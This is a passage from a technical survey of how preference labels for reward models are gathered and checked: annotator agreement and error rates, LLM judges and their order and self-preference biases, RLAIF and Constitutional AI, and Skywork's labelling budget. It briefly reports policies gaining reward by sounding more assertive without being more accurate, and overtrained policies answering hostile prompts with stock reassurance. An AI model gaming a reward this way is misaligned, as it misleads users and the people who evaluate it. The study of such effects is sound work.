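| Is this answer safe or unsafe? | 88 | 2 | 10 | 90% | 87% | 0.23 |

In the top row, one annotator chose the left answer 52 times and the other 55 times. Chance agreement is therefore 0.52 × 0.55 + 0.48 × 0.45 = 0.502, and κ = (0.73 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) = 0.46. In the bottom row, each annotator called 93 answers safe, so they would agree on most answers even without reading them. Of the 12 answers that at least one annotator flagged as unsafe, both flagged two.

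For graded labels, researchers often measure agreement with quadratic-weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two grades. A disagreement between "much better" and "much worse" therefore lowers the score far more than one between neighbouring grades.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022) reports it for crowd workers who had passed a qualification test and were looking for factual errors in summaries. Alpha was 0.56 for errors that added information absent from the source, and 0.19 for errors that misrepresented the source's content. The same annotators can therefore agree fairly well on one question and only slightly more than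 chance on another.

### What filtering does to agreement

HelpSteer2's first annotations had a weighted kappa of 0.47 for helpfulness. The researchers and their supplier, Scale AI, then clarified how the guidelines applied to awkward cases, collected up to five ratings per response and kept the three that agreed most closely. Reviewers checked every annotation at least twice, and the supplier removed work from people who consistently disagreed with others. Kappa rose to 0.71, then to 0.79 after the researchers discarded the 10% of samples whose ratings still differed by more than two points. In all, they excluded about half of the annotations.

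Coherence improved much less, from 0.17 to 0.43. Nearly every answer was coherent, with an average score of 3.6 out of 4, so this may be the safe-or-unsafe problem again.

HelpSteer2-Preference provides a figure for each stage of filtering:

| Stage | Weighted κ |
|---|---|
| All preference labels | 0.489 |
| Keep the three closest labels per pair, and drop pairs where these differ by more than 2 | 0.843 |
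| Also drop pairs whose average preference rounds to zero | 0.878 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that removing outliers is an effective way to improve agreement, but an improvement was almost guaranteed because the filter selects for agreement. The scale has no zero, so if three labels lie within two points of each other but favour different answers, they must be a mix of −1s and 1s. Their average is then −1/3 or 1/3, which rounds to zero, so the last filter drops the pair. Wherever three labels remain, they all favour the same answer, and the kappa of 0.878 measures only how well annotators agree about the strength of the preference.

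That unanimity can be misleading. If five annotators give 2, 2, 3, −2 and −3, the rule keeps only 2, 2 and 3, so a three-to-two split enters the training set as a unanimous preference.

HelpSteer3-Preference used the same procedure and reports a kappa of 0.890. The paper compares this with 0.878 for the earlier dataset, but only the new figure includes pairs whose scores average to zero. The comparable earlier figure appears to be 0.843.

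Annotators in HelpSteer3 differed from each other about as much on multilingual prompts as on general ones, even though kappa was lower for the multilingual prompts (0.857 compared with 0.896). Preferences on the multilingual prompts clustered nearer the middle of the scale, with a standard deviation of 1.70 compared with 2.04, and this lowers kappa by itself. The average squared difference between two annotators is roughly 2 × (1 − κ) × the variance, which comes to 0.87 for the general prompts and 0.83 for the multilingual ones.

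### From agreement to an error rate

Agreement between annotators also gives a rough idea of how often a label is wrong. Suppose that every pair has a right answer, and that two annotators each miss it at rate e, independently of one another. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

p = (1 − e)² + e², which gives e = (1 − √(2p − 1)) / 2.

InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Putting p = 0.73 into the formula gives e = (1 − 0.678) / 2, or about 16%. A perfect reward model would match a single annotator's label only 84% of the time, because the other 16% are wrong. The majority label from three annotators is wrong when at least two of them are wrong, which has probability 3e²(1 − e) + e³, or about 7%.

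Annotator error lowers a reward model's measured accuracy. InstructGPT's reward models predicted 72.4% of the preferences of annotators whose labels they had trained on. If a model's mistakes are independent of the annotators', its accuracy against the right answers, a, satisfies a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = 0.724, where e is the annotators' error rate. With e at about 16%, a is about 83%, so the models were roughly as accurate as one annotator.

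All of this depends on the assumptions. Other explanations fit 73% agreement equally well:

| Explanation of 73% agreement | One label is wrong | A majority of three is wrong | A very large majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors at the same rate on every pair | 16% | 7% | 0% |
| No errors on 46% of pairs, coin flips on the other 54% | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| Everyone makes the same mistake on 10% of pairs, with independent errors on the rest | 27% | 18% | 10% |

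Real pairs vary in difficulty, as Sun and colleagues' model of annotator accuracy assumes. If annotators are equally skilled and err independently on each pair, 16% is then the lowest average error rate that fits 73% agreement, so the 84% ceiling is optimistic. Shared mistakes are a bigger problem because they count as agreement. If all three annotators wrongly prefer C, agreement alone can't distinguish their unanimous label from a correct one.

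InstructGPT's figures show that the formula can mislead. The researchers hired a second group of annotators without a screening test, and its members agreed with one another 77% of the time. The formula gives them an error rate of 13%, lower than that of the screened group. They may have been more accurate, but they may instead have had easier pairs or made the same mistakes as one another more often.

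### Carelessness, hard questions and different values

Annotators disagree for several reasons, and a single agreement figure mixes them together.

A careless annotator clicks without reading and makes errors across many pairs. Developers can identify this person by including some pairs with known answers or by asking annotators to label the same pair twice. They can then fix the problem by removing that person's labels or outvoting them with labels from other annotators.

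On a hard question, careful annotators disagree because the answers are nearly equal or because they can't tell which one is right. This kind of disagreement depends on which pair of answers they are comparing. Extra votes help little when each vote is close to random, but more time, relevant expertise or permission to look things up may help. HelpSteer3's annotators could use a search engine for this reason.

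Developers would like to know in advance which pairs annotators will disagree on. In the 2026 survey, predictions based only on the text of the two answers explained 10.4% of the variation in disagreement across HelpSteer3, but 1.5% within the code subset and 0.6% within the general subset. Much of the overall figure may come from recognising multilingual pairs, which had more disagreement. The most disputed pairs had also already been removed from HelpSteer3, which left less variation to predict.

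Annotators with different values can disagree without either making an error. Suppose that 84% of people prefer a short, plain answer about pasta and 16% prefer one that explains the physics. Two annotators picked at random would agree 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of the time, the same rate as in the error calculation. A majority vote of three would overrule most of the minority's preferences as if they were errors, and with enough annotators the minority's preferences would disappear from the labels.

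The InstructGPT researchers tested how well reward models predicted the preferences of annotators whose labels were not used in training. They split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four of them, and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the fifth group, compared with 72.4% for the groups used in training. The small drop suggests that the groups had similar preferences. But the researchers had chosen the annotators partly because their rankings agreed with the researchers' own. Of the 19 who answered a survey, three-quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well the reward models would predict other people's preferences.

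Filters that drop disputed pairs remove careless labels, but they also remove hard questions and real differences in values. HelpSteer2 allowed ratings to differ by up to two points because some differences come from "inherent subjectivity or individual preferences". Annotators' written reasons can help to distinguish these causes. Two annotators who both notice that one output is longer, but disagree about whether that is good, have different tastes. If only one of them notices that the output's advice is wrong, the other has made a mistake.

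The way a company trains its annotators may also matter. In HelpSteer3, annotators from Scale AI mostly rated one answer "better", while ratings from Translated's annotators, who handled the multilingual prompts, clustered around no preference. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to make stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and produced answers of more similar quality. If the training is responsible, a "slightly better" from one supplier could mean the same as a "better" from the other. Developers who plan to use preference strength should have all their suppliers label some of the same pairs.

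### Confident wrong answers

Agreement figures can't reveal a mistake that most people make, so researchers have to look for such mistakes by experiment. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers varied how assertive and complex a model's outputs were, then asked people to mark the errors in them. Assertiveness distorted people's error ratings, and people also preferred the more assertive outputs overall. Their preference scores reflected many kinds of error, but they gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistencies.

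The danger with C is that if annotators reward confidence, a reward model fitted to their labels will too, and a policy trained on its scores can raise its reward by sounding surer without being right more often. The paper found preliminary evidence that training on human preferences may increase assertiveness disproportionately. The outputs and annotators date from 2023, so the size of the effect may have changed. However, stronger models write more convincing prose and make mistakes that are harder to find, so there is little reason to think the problem has gone away.

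HelpSteer2-Preference offers some contrary evidence. When a language model classified the annotators' written reasons, 61% discussed correctness. Only 5.9% mentioned style, such as friendliness or authority, and 1.4% mentioned whether an answer agreed with the user's views or matched the user's writing style. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that their instructions kept annotators focused on substance. This is a weak test, because a person swayed by a confident tone will usually say that the answer was correct. It would be more convincing to vary the tone while holding the content fixed and see whether the labels change.

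HelpSteer2-Preference's annotators favoured the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or annotators may have given more weight to what they had just read. Developers can keep either cause from biasing the labels by randomising the order of the answers. Lambert mentions evidence that the opening of an answer has an outsized effect on preferences, and asks whether the person who writes a prompt should label the answers to it. Someone whose prompt contains their own opinion may prefer the answer that agrees with it, and a reward model can learn that preference.

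Careful fact-checking is slow, so annotators are tempted to ask a chatbot. HelpSteer3's instructions ban using language-model tools and copying AI-generated text, and both suppliers took measures to enforce this. An annotator who relies on a chatbot passes on its errors as human judgement, and others who consult the same chatbot will repeat them. If two of three annotators copy its verdict, that verdict becomes the majority label. Copying also raises agreement, so a filter that keeps the labels closest to each other tends to keep the copied ones.

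## Labels from another model or an automatic check

Some annotators copy a chatbot's verdict even though their instructions forbid it. Developers can also choose to replace annotators with a *judge model*, a language model that labels or scores candidates. Some pairs don't need a judge, because a program can check the answers or the way developers produced the pair already determines which candidate is better.

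### How a judge labels a pair

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) describe the usual procedure in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. The prompt to the judge gives instructions about what makes a candidate good, followed by the state and the two candidates, numbered 1 and 2. It ends with a phrase such as "Preferred Response=", so that the next token should be a 1 or a 2. The developers then read the probability that the judge assigns to each number.

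Suppose the judge compares pasta answers A and C, with A shown first. It gives "1" a probability of 0.72 and "2" a probability of 0.18, and the remaining 0.10 goes to other tokens. The preference for A is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) = 0.80. The developers then swap the answers, so that A is number 2, and run the judge again. It gives "2" a probability of 0.54 and "1" a probability of 0.36, so the preference for A is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.60. The label is the average of the two preferences, 0.70.

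This is a *soft label*. A hard label would record only that A won. A reward model fits the soft label best when it scores A above C by log(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85, whereas with a hard label a wider gap always fits better.

The two orders can also point to different winners:

| Preference for A, shown first | Preference for A, shown second | Average | Winner in each order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | A, A |
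| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.55 | A, C |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | A, C |

Lee and colleagues always average the results from the two orders. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), which uses a judge to compare systems, counts a win only when the judge picks the same system in both orders, and a tie otherwise. For training data, developers can also drop pairs where the judge's choice changes with the order.

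All these rules lose information. Suppose the content of the answers alone would give A a 71% preference (0.9 in log-odds), and the judge adds 3 to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first. A then gets 98% when it comes first and 11% when it comes second, which average to 54%. Averaging the log-odds would recover the 71%, but only if the order effect is the same size in both passes.

Many developers have the judge write its reasoning before its verdict. In Lee and colleagues' tests on summaries, this raised agreement with human labels from 76.1% to 77.5%. Other additions to the prompt lowered agreement. Including eight worked examples, for instance, reduced it from 77.4% to 69.8%.

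Reasoning also makes the soft label a poor measure of uncertainty. The judge has usually written which output is better before it gives its verdict, so the probability is close to 0 or 1 however uncertain the comparison is. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) clamped these labels to between 0.40 and 0.60, so 0.98 became 0.60. Without the limit, their policies learned to give more extreme answers. Averaging over several samples of reasoning may also help, but the results conflict. Bai and colleagues got a small improvement from five samples, while Lee and colleagues found that sixteen samples at a temperature of 1 cut agreement from 78.0% to 72.8%.

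### Constitutional AI, RLAIF and UltraFeedback

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They first had a helpful assistant criticise and rewrite its own answers to harmful requests, and fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. That model gave two answers to each of 182,831 prompts. A second model chose the less harmful answer according to one of 16 written principles, picked at random for each pair. They added 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness and trained one reward model on the mixture. Soft labels worked much better than hard ones when the second model did not reason before choosing.

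Crowdworkers found the resulting policies less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than policies trained on human labels for both qualities. But the two sets of labels followed different instructions. The people who labelled the earlier data chose the more harmless answer, which probably rewarded refusing to engage. The crowdworkers in the final test were told to prefer answers that explained the problem. The result therefore shows that a written principle can replace human harm labels, but not that the model was a better labeller than people given the same instructions. Training for too long produced policies that told users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most hostile prompts.

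To compare human and AI labels directly, Lee and colleagues at Google trained one reward model on the human labels in existing datasets of pairs and another on labels from PaLM 2 Large for the same pairs. They then trained a policy against each reward model. Training a policy from AI labels in this way is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

| | Model labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
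| Summaries people preferred to the supervised model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful answers people preferred to the supervised model's | 63% | 64% |
| Answers people rated harmless | 88% | 76% |
| Reward model's accuracy on held-out human labels: summaries | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| The same: helpfulness | 67.8% | 76.0% |
| The same: harmlessness | 69.7% | 72.1% |

The small differences in the top two rows are not statistically significant, and people had no clear preference when they compared the two policies directly. The reward models trained on model labels were worse at predicting human choices, yet the policies trained with them were as good or better. Part of the accuracy gap may arise because a reward model trained on human labels can learn the habits of its particular annotators, which helps it predict their other labels.

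The paper also compares the judge's 78% agreement with human labels on summaries to the 73–77% agreement among people. This comparison favors the judge because the researchers kept only the pairs on which annotators were highly confident.

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used the approach to build a public dataset of the same name. For each prompt, they sampled answers from four models, out of a pool of 17. GPT-4 then scored each answer from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written reason. They gave it all four answers at once so that it would score them by the same standard. The scores yield 340,025 preference pairs.

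A reward model trained only on these scores predicted human choices in four other datasets with an average accuracy of 66.8%. Adding human-labelled data raised this to 71.0%. But that data came from three of the four datasets, and accuracy on the fourth, WebGPT, hardly changed (65.1% and 65.2%). The model had therefore learned more from the human labels about those three datasets than about preferences in general.

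Model labels are now routine. Lambert says that many teams new to preference training skip human data and use model labels or ready-made reward models, though the balance between human and model labels in the latest commercial models is unknown. He also says that the use of model judges has spread from labelling pairs to evaluating finished models and scoring answers against rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. Showing the judge the two answers in both orders has become a common precaution. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) includes this in its test of judges, and *Judge's Verdict* (2025) does the same when a judge compares an answer with a reference.

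### Order and length

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including models released as late as March 2026. Six of them show the range of results. MT-Bench measures the judge's agreement with human preferences between chat answers, and JudgeBench measures whether the judge picks the objectively correct answer. The order lean is how far one position's share of wins is from 50%.

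| Judge | Order lean (points) | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 | 84.9% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.5 | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.7 | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 | 81.0% | 64.5% |

Order can change many verdicts even when the lean is small, because reversals in opposite directions cancel out. If swapping the answers reverses half of the verdicts, and half of those reversals favour the first answer, the lean is zero. A large lean does set a minimum reversal rate. Ignoring ties, at least 38% of Qwen's verdicts must reverse to produce its lean of 19.2 points.

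Reversal rates are often high. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test on answers containing advertising, eight judges changed their verdict after a swap 31.4% of the time on average, and the best did so 24.4% of the time. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found reversals in 55.4% of pairs for four open-weight model families from 2024. Random indecision can't explain a rate that high, because a judge that picks one answer with probability p, independently each time, reverses with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%.

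A judge's lean towards one position also depends on the task. GPT-4o-mini leaned by only 4.7 points on MT-Bench, but in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) it reversed 78.7% of its verdicts on one set of long texts. The direction of the lean varies between judges too. When PaLM 2 Large stuck to one position, it nearly always chose the first answer, while the smallest PaLM 2 nearly always chose the second. Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned strongly towards the second on the summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026). Developers therefore have to measure the lean on their own pairs.

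Most of these reversals occur when the two texts are close in quality, which is where they do the least damage. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found this by comparing judges' verdicts on texts that people had already scored. Repeating the question with the texts in the same order doesn't reveal the problem. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same verdicts every time Norman and colleagues asked, yet they had the two largest leans of the 21.

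Judges' preference for long answers now looks weaker. Norman and colleagues report a correlation of at most about 0.01 between the difference in length and the verdict, for every judge. But they didn't hold quality constant, so a preference for length could be hidden if the longer answers in their pairs were also slightly worse. They also used only one set of instructions. In Lee and colleagues' study, people and the judge seem to have rewarded length about equally. Training on model labels lengthened summaries from 132 characters to 164, and training on human labels lengthened them to 161. After a statistical correction for length, the win rates fell from 71% and 73% to 59% and 61%.

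### A preference for familiar text

A judge that scores its own answers highly may be biased, or its answers may be good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) distinguishes these cases by comparing the judge's scores with trusted scores for the same answers. Awuni and colleagues instead ask whether a model family's answers score higher with a judge from that family than with other judges.

In their data, Qwen's judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available support, and the other judges gave them 54.4%. Yi's answers got 49.7% from Yi's judge and 42.1% from the others, so each family gained 7.6 points from its own judge. The average gain across the four families was 6.7 points. A simpler measure, which compared the support each judge gave its own family with the support it gave other families, made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi unbiased, only because Qwen's answers were better.

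Other studies find that the effect varies between models and can reverse. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers after controlling for quality, older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge favoured its own family by 3.8 points, while a Qwen judge penalised its own family by 2.8 points.

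In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the judges' bias toward their own model family. The judges probably respond to familiar wording. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned about twice as much probability per token to text from their own family as to other text. Adjusting for this difference reduced the family bias by 61%, though the researchers don't claim that familiarity causes it.

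How much a judge's bias towards its own model family harms a reward model depends on where the candidates come from. If both candidates come from the same policy, the bias raises both scores and largely cancels out. It does not cancel out in a mixed pool such as UltraFeedback's, where GPT-4 scored its own answers alongside those of 16 other models. Using a judge from a family outside the pool avoids the most obvious form of this bias.

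### Questions the judge can't answer

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B score within two points of the best judges on MT-Bench, but they pick the correct answer on JudgeBench only two-thirds of the time, compared with about half for guessing. A judge can recognise a clear, polite and well-organised answer without the knowledge needed to tell whether it is true. Marking down pasta answer C, for example, requires the knowledge that a lower boiling point lengthens the cooking time.

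The weakness shrinks when the judge is given the correct answer. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge that received the correct answers to factual questions agreed with a human annotator 98% to 100% of the time. The questions were easier than JudgeBench's, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

Some model judges are too strict even when they have a reference answer. On legal questions with official answers, the judge in *Beyond Case Law* (2026) agreed with people 88.3% of the time. It rejected 15% of the answers that people had accepted, often because they were correct but less detailed than the reference, and accepted about 3% of those that people had rejected. Long written arguments are even harder to grade. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models wrote the judgment required in a Polish legal examination. All of them failed, and another model's grades differed substantially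 from the human grades.

### Are model labels good enough?

The main argument for model labels is that policies trained with them perform well. Lee and colleagues' policies did as well with model labels as with human labels, at an estimated cost per label less than a tenth as high. Model labels can also match a group's view better than one person's labels do. When Cui and colleagues had three people label 400 pairs as a win, loss or tie, GPT-4 matched the majority on 68.6% of the pairs. Each person matched the majority of the other judges, GPT-4 included, on 60% to 63%. Developers who change their minds about what they want can also rewrite the instructions and relabel everything without retraining human labellers.

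The objection is that a judge's errors are systematic. Training a reward model on enough pairs averages out annotators' mistakes if they are unrelated, but if a judge prefers confident answers like C whenever it doesn't know the physics, more labels only strengthen that preference in the reward model. Every reward model trained on the same public dataset learns the same mistake. Human annotators share errors too, including a preference for assertive answers, but thousands of people are less likely to share all of them than thousands of calls to one model.

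A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two judges are each right on 80% of output pairs. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 68% of pairs and are right on 94% of those. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on every pair but are still right on only 80%, so the second judge adds no information despite the higher agreement. In Awuni and colleagues' test, the panel of four model families matched the human consensus on 57.1% of pairs, compared with 42.1% for always giving the most common label.

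Testing a policy with the same judge that labelled its training data hides the judge's errors. Cui and colleagues' policy won an average of 67.3% of its comparisons over three test sets when GPT-4 judged them, and 64.3% when people did. These averages were close because GPT-4's errors on individual sets happened to offset each other. On one set, the policy won 61.0% of comparisons judged by GPT-4 but 46.3% of those judged by people. On another, it won 57.1% with GPT-4 and 68.1% with people.

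Lee and colleagues' result is good evidence for tasks like theirs, where most of what matters is in the text the judge is given, such as a post and its summary or the tone and safety of a reply. It is much weaker evidence for questions that require knowledge missing from that text. For those, developers need a reference answer, an expert or a mechanical check. For other tasks, they could have people label a random sample of pairs without seeing the judge's verdicts, to check whether its errors are biased in one direction.

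### Labels that need no judge

In mathematics and code, answer keys and program tests often replace learned scores. They can also label pairs, because a candidate that passes is better than one that fails. If five of eight candidates are correct, they give 15 pairs. If all eight are correct, they give none, and this happens 43% of the time when the policy solves the problem with probability 0.9. Developers therefore need problems that the policy sometimes gets wrong.

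The outcome reward models that Lambert describes in *Reward Modeling* learn from correct-or-incorrect labels without pairing the outputs. The label doesn't reflect the reasoning, so a solution that reaches the right number through two cancelling errors counts as correct. Similarly, a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input.

Developers can also create the difference between two candidates themselves. Lambert's example is a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The developer asks a model for the poem twice, once with the letter rule and once without it. The first poem opens with "Golden swimmer" and the second with "In circles bright". The developer then pairs both poems with the full request, including the rule, and labels the first as better.

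No one has to read either poem, but the label assumes that the model followed the rule when it was given the rule and broke it otherwise. The second assumption can easily be wrong for a rule such as "use fewer than 200 words", because the model may write a short poem without being told to. For a rule this simple, a few lines of code can check both candidates and discard pairs where both follow the rule or both break it.

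Lambert thinks the poem written without the rule is also the weaker poem, so a reward model could fit the label by learning about poetic quality and ignoring the letter g. A pair in which the better-written poem breaks the rule would teach it to distinguish quality from following the rule.

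## What labels cost and how to divide a budget

Developers rarely publish what they pay for labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account for preference pairs. The team at Skywork AI had fewer than 20 annotators, who took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per pair and together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. Each labelled pair cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. The work lasted about nine months, so at those rates the team produced roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels for $8,000 to $80,000. Some of the researchers also labelled pairs without pay, and this estimate leaves out the value of their time.

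Model labels are far cheaper than human labels. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) gives a price of $0.01 or less per evaluation. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares people and models on a simpler task, detecting hate speech on TikTok. 530 human labels cost $44, or about $0.08 each, and 25,000 model labels cost $29, or about $0.001 each. Of the four language models trained as classifiers, three performed better when trained on the $29 of model labels than on the full $316 set of human labels. The fourth performed better with the human labels.

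Expert labels cost more because experts charge more per hour and need longer for each pair. For example, an expert who earns $60 an hour and spends ten minutes on a pair costs $10 a label. When a pair needed specialist knowledge, Liu and colleagues relied on language models with search and other tools instead of paying experts.

Lambert puts a small contract with a labelling company at about $500,000 for six weeks of deliveries. Suppliers often discount the first batches, and developers who want mathematics or code labelled have to book annotators weeks ahead. Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that they never used in a final model. Developers also discard labels from the deliveries they do use. HelpSteer2 excluded about half of its annotations, which roughly doubled the price of each one it kept.

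The same budget may also have to pay for example answers for supervised training before reinforcement learning. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) found that a wide range of splits between the two stages performed within 2% to 10% of the best one. The range was wider for larger models, and experiments on small models predicted it well. Developers can therefore use small models to find a reasonable split and spend more effort on deciding which labels to buy.

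### How Skywork extended its human labels

Liu and colleagues collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and used 26 million of them to train eight reward models. Generating new answers would have cost too much, so they spent their money checking existing labels.

The researchers started with 80,000 pairs. Language models described each pair by its type of task, whether it had an objective answer, how controversial it was, and what the user probably wanted. The models also wrote a short guideline for judging that pair. An annotator then chose the better candidate, using a search engine to check facts and a language model to run any code. Annotators could consult chatbots but had to make the final decision themselves. They gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. The researchers call the resulting labels *gold*.

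Language models supplied a larger set of *silver* labels. The researchers trained a reward model on the silver labels, tested it on the gold ones, and looked for more pairs like those it got wrong. Let p be the probability that the reward model assigns to the annotator's choice. If p was 0.5 or less, they retrieved eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. Otherwise they retrieved 8(1 − p), rounded up, which is four pairs at p = 0.6 and one at p = 0.95.

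If the annotator preferred pasta answer A but the reward model preferred C, the researchers would retrieve eight pairs with similar prompts and have several language models label them. The models' instructions included up to eight gold pairs as worked examples, so each human label helped produce many silver ones. After eight rounds, the researchers had about a million pairs.

The second stage used no new human labels. The researchers trained another reward model on gold labels alone. They kept a pair only if this model agreed with its existing label and either the first reward model or the language models did too. About 5 million pairs passed. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and 92% of those it reversed. For a filter that combined two older reward models, the figures were only 71% and 60%.

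The best model trained on the 26 million pairs has 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8 over seven benchmarks. The best earlier open reward model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. Adding pairs from the 14 million rejected pairs, with their labels reversed, raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average to 88.6.

### Quantity against quality

Liu and colleagues used an early version of the collection, with 16 million pairs, to separate the effects of checking and size. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the initial reward model, whereas adding checked pairs kept improving the results. A reward model trained on all the existing public datasets together averaged 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset.

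The next table gives average benchmark scores during the first stage. "Reversed rejects" means the researchers also trained on rejected pairs after swapping their labels.

| Training data | Start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked pairs | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Pairs filtered by models without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| The same, plus reversed rejects | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| Pairs filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
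| The same, plus reversed rejects | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Human guidance was therefore worth about 5 points without the reversed rejects and 8.5 points with them.

The value of a human label depended heavily on how the annotator worked. In a separate test, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the initial reward model by 0.4 points. Giving annotators the written descriptions of each pair raised the gain to 1.1 points, and allowing search and other tools raised it to 3.2. Each set of labels covered a different subset of pairs, and the choice of subset alone could change the score by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain may be chance. The 3.2-point gain is much larger than that, which suggests spending on more careful checking before buying more labels.

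Liu and colleagues also report that 290,000 pairs, or 1.8% of the 16 million, were enough to beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model. A developer can't reproduce this result by buying labels for an arbitrary 290,000 pairs, because the filters that selected the original pairs depended on the gold labels.

### Skywork's budgeting advice

The paper divides the cost into three parts:

budget ≈ gold pairs × $0.50 + silver pairs × $0.05 + automatically filtered pairs × $0.01.

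These prices are assumptions for a worked example. The researchers recommend roughly 100,000 gold pairs, which would use up a budget of $50,000. As an alternative, they suggest 50,000 gold pairs, 500,000 silver pairs and several million filtered ones, but the gold and silver pairs alone already cost $50,000. A version that fits the budget is:

| Type of label | Pairs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | 50,000 | $25,000 |
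| Silver | 200,000 | $10,000 |
| Automatically filtered | 1,500,000 | $15,000 |

Nobody has tested this split, and a team working at Skywork's pace would need 17 to 25 weeks to produce the gold labels. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers stop adding data when another million filtered pairs raises the average benchmark score by less than a chosen amount, such as 0.3 points. At the assumed price, each additional million pairs costs $10,000.

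### One label per pair or three?

If a developer spends the whole $50,000 on human labels at $0.50 each, it buys 100,000 labels, enough to label 100,000 pairs once or 33,333 pairs three times. If annotators agree with each other 73% of the time and make independent errors, a single label is wrong about 16% of the time and a majority vote of three is wrong about 7% of the time.

We can compare the two plans by counting a correct label as +1 and a wrong one as −1. With error rate e, the average is 1 − 2e, or 0.68 when e is 16%. Errors multiply the strength of the pattern the reward model has to learn by 1 − 2e, while the random variation in the labels stays about the same. The strength of the evidence is therefore roughly proportional to n(1 − 2e)², where n is the number of pairs.

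| | One label per pair | Three labels per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 100,000 | 33,333 |
| Wrong labels | 16% | 7% |
| Signal, n(1 − 2e)² | about 46,000 | about 25,000 |

If new pairs are free, labelling each pair once gives nearly twice the signal of labelling each pair three times, because the reward model learns more from a new pair than from a second label on an old one. If each pair costs an extra $2 to produce, perhaps because the policy has to complete a long task with software tools, the budget covers 20,000 pairs labelled once, with a signal of about 9,200, or 14,286 pairs labelled three times, with a signal of about 10,600. With these error rates, three labels per pair are better once a new pair costs more than about $1.13.

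The formula also assumes that errors are independent, and Skywork's results show how badly it can fail when they aren't. Even if a quarter of the 12 million unchecked labels were wrong, the formula would give them a signal of 3 million, far more than 80,000 perfect labels would provide. Yet the unchecked labels added almost nothing, probably because many of the errors were systematic or because the pairs taught the reward model little that it hadn't already learned.

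If annotators share an error, more labels from the same group only repeat it, whether on new pairs or old ones. A developer might instead pay an expert to relabel a small random sample.

Repeated labels are also worth buying for a test set, where label errors make a good reward model look worse than it is. Suppose the model is right on 85% of pairs and the developer can afford 3,000 test labels. Its measured accuracy would be about 74% on 3,000 pairs labelled once and about 80% on 1,000 pairs labelled three times. The smaller test set increases the random error only from 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points. Repeated labels also show how often annotators disagree, which the developer needs to know to interpret the score.

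Tests can combine cheap labels with fewer trusted ones. In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), the cheap judge cost about one-sixteenth as much as the trusted one, which was itself a language model. The most precise estimate would have required trusted labels on about 17% of items, taking roughly 73% of the budget. The study used them on only 5% and still ranked the systems it tested with 94% accuracy, at one-fourteenth of the cost of using trusted labels throughout.

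### Sending only some pairs to people

Developers can have a model label every pair and pay people to correct only the doubtful labels. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to find those labels. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and the researchers train the reward model on the results. For each pair, they then take the reward model's score for the answer GPT-4o preferred and subtract its score for the other answer.

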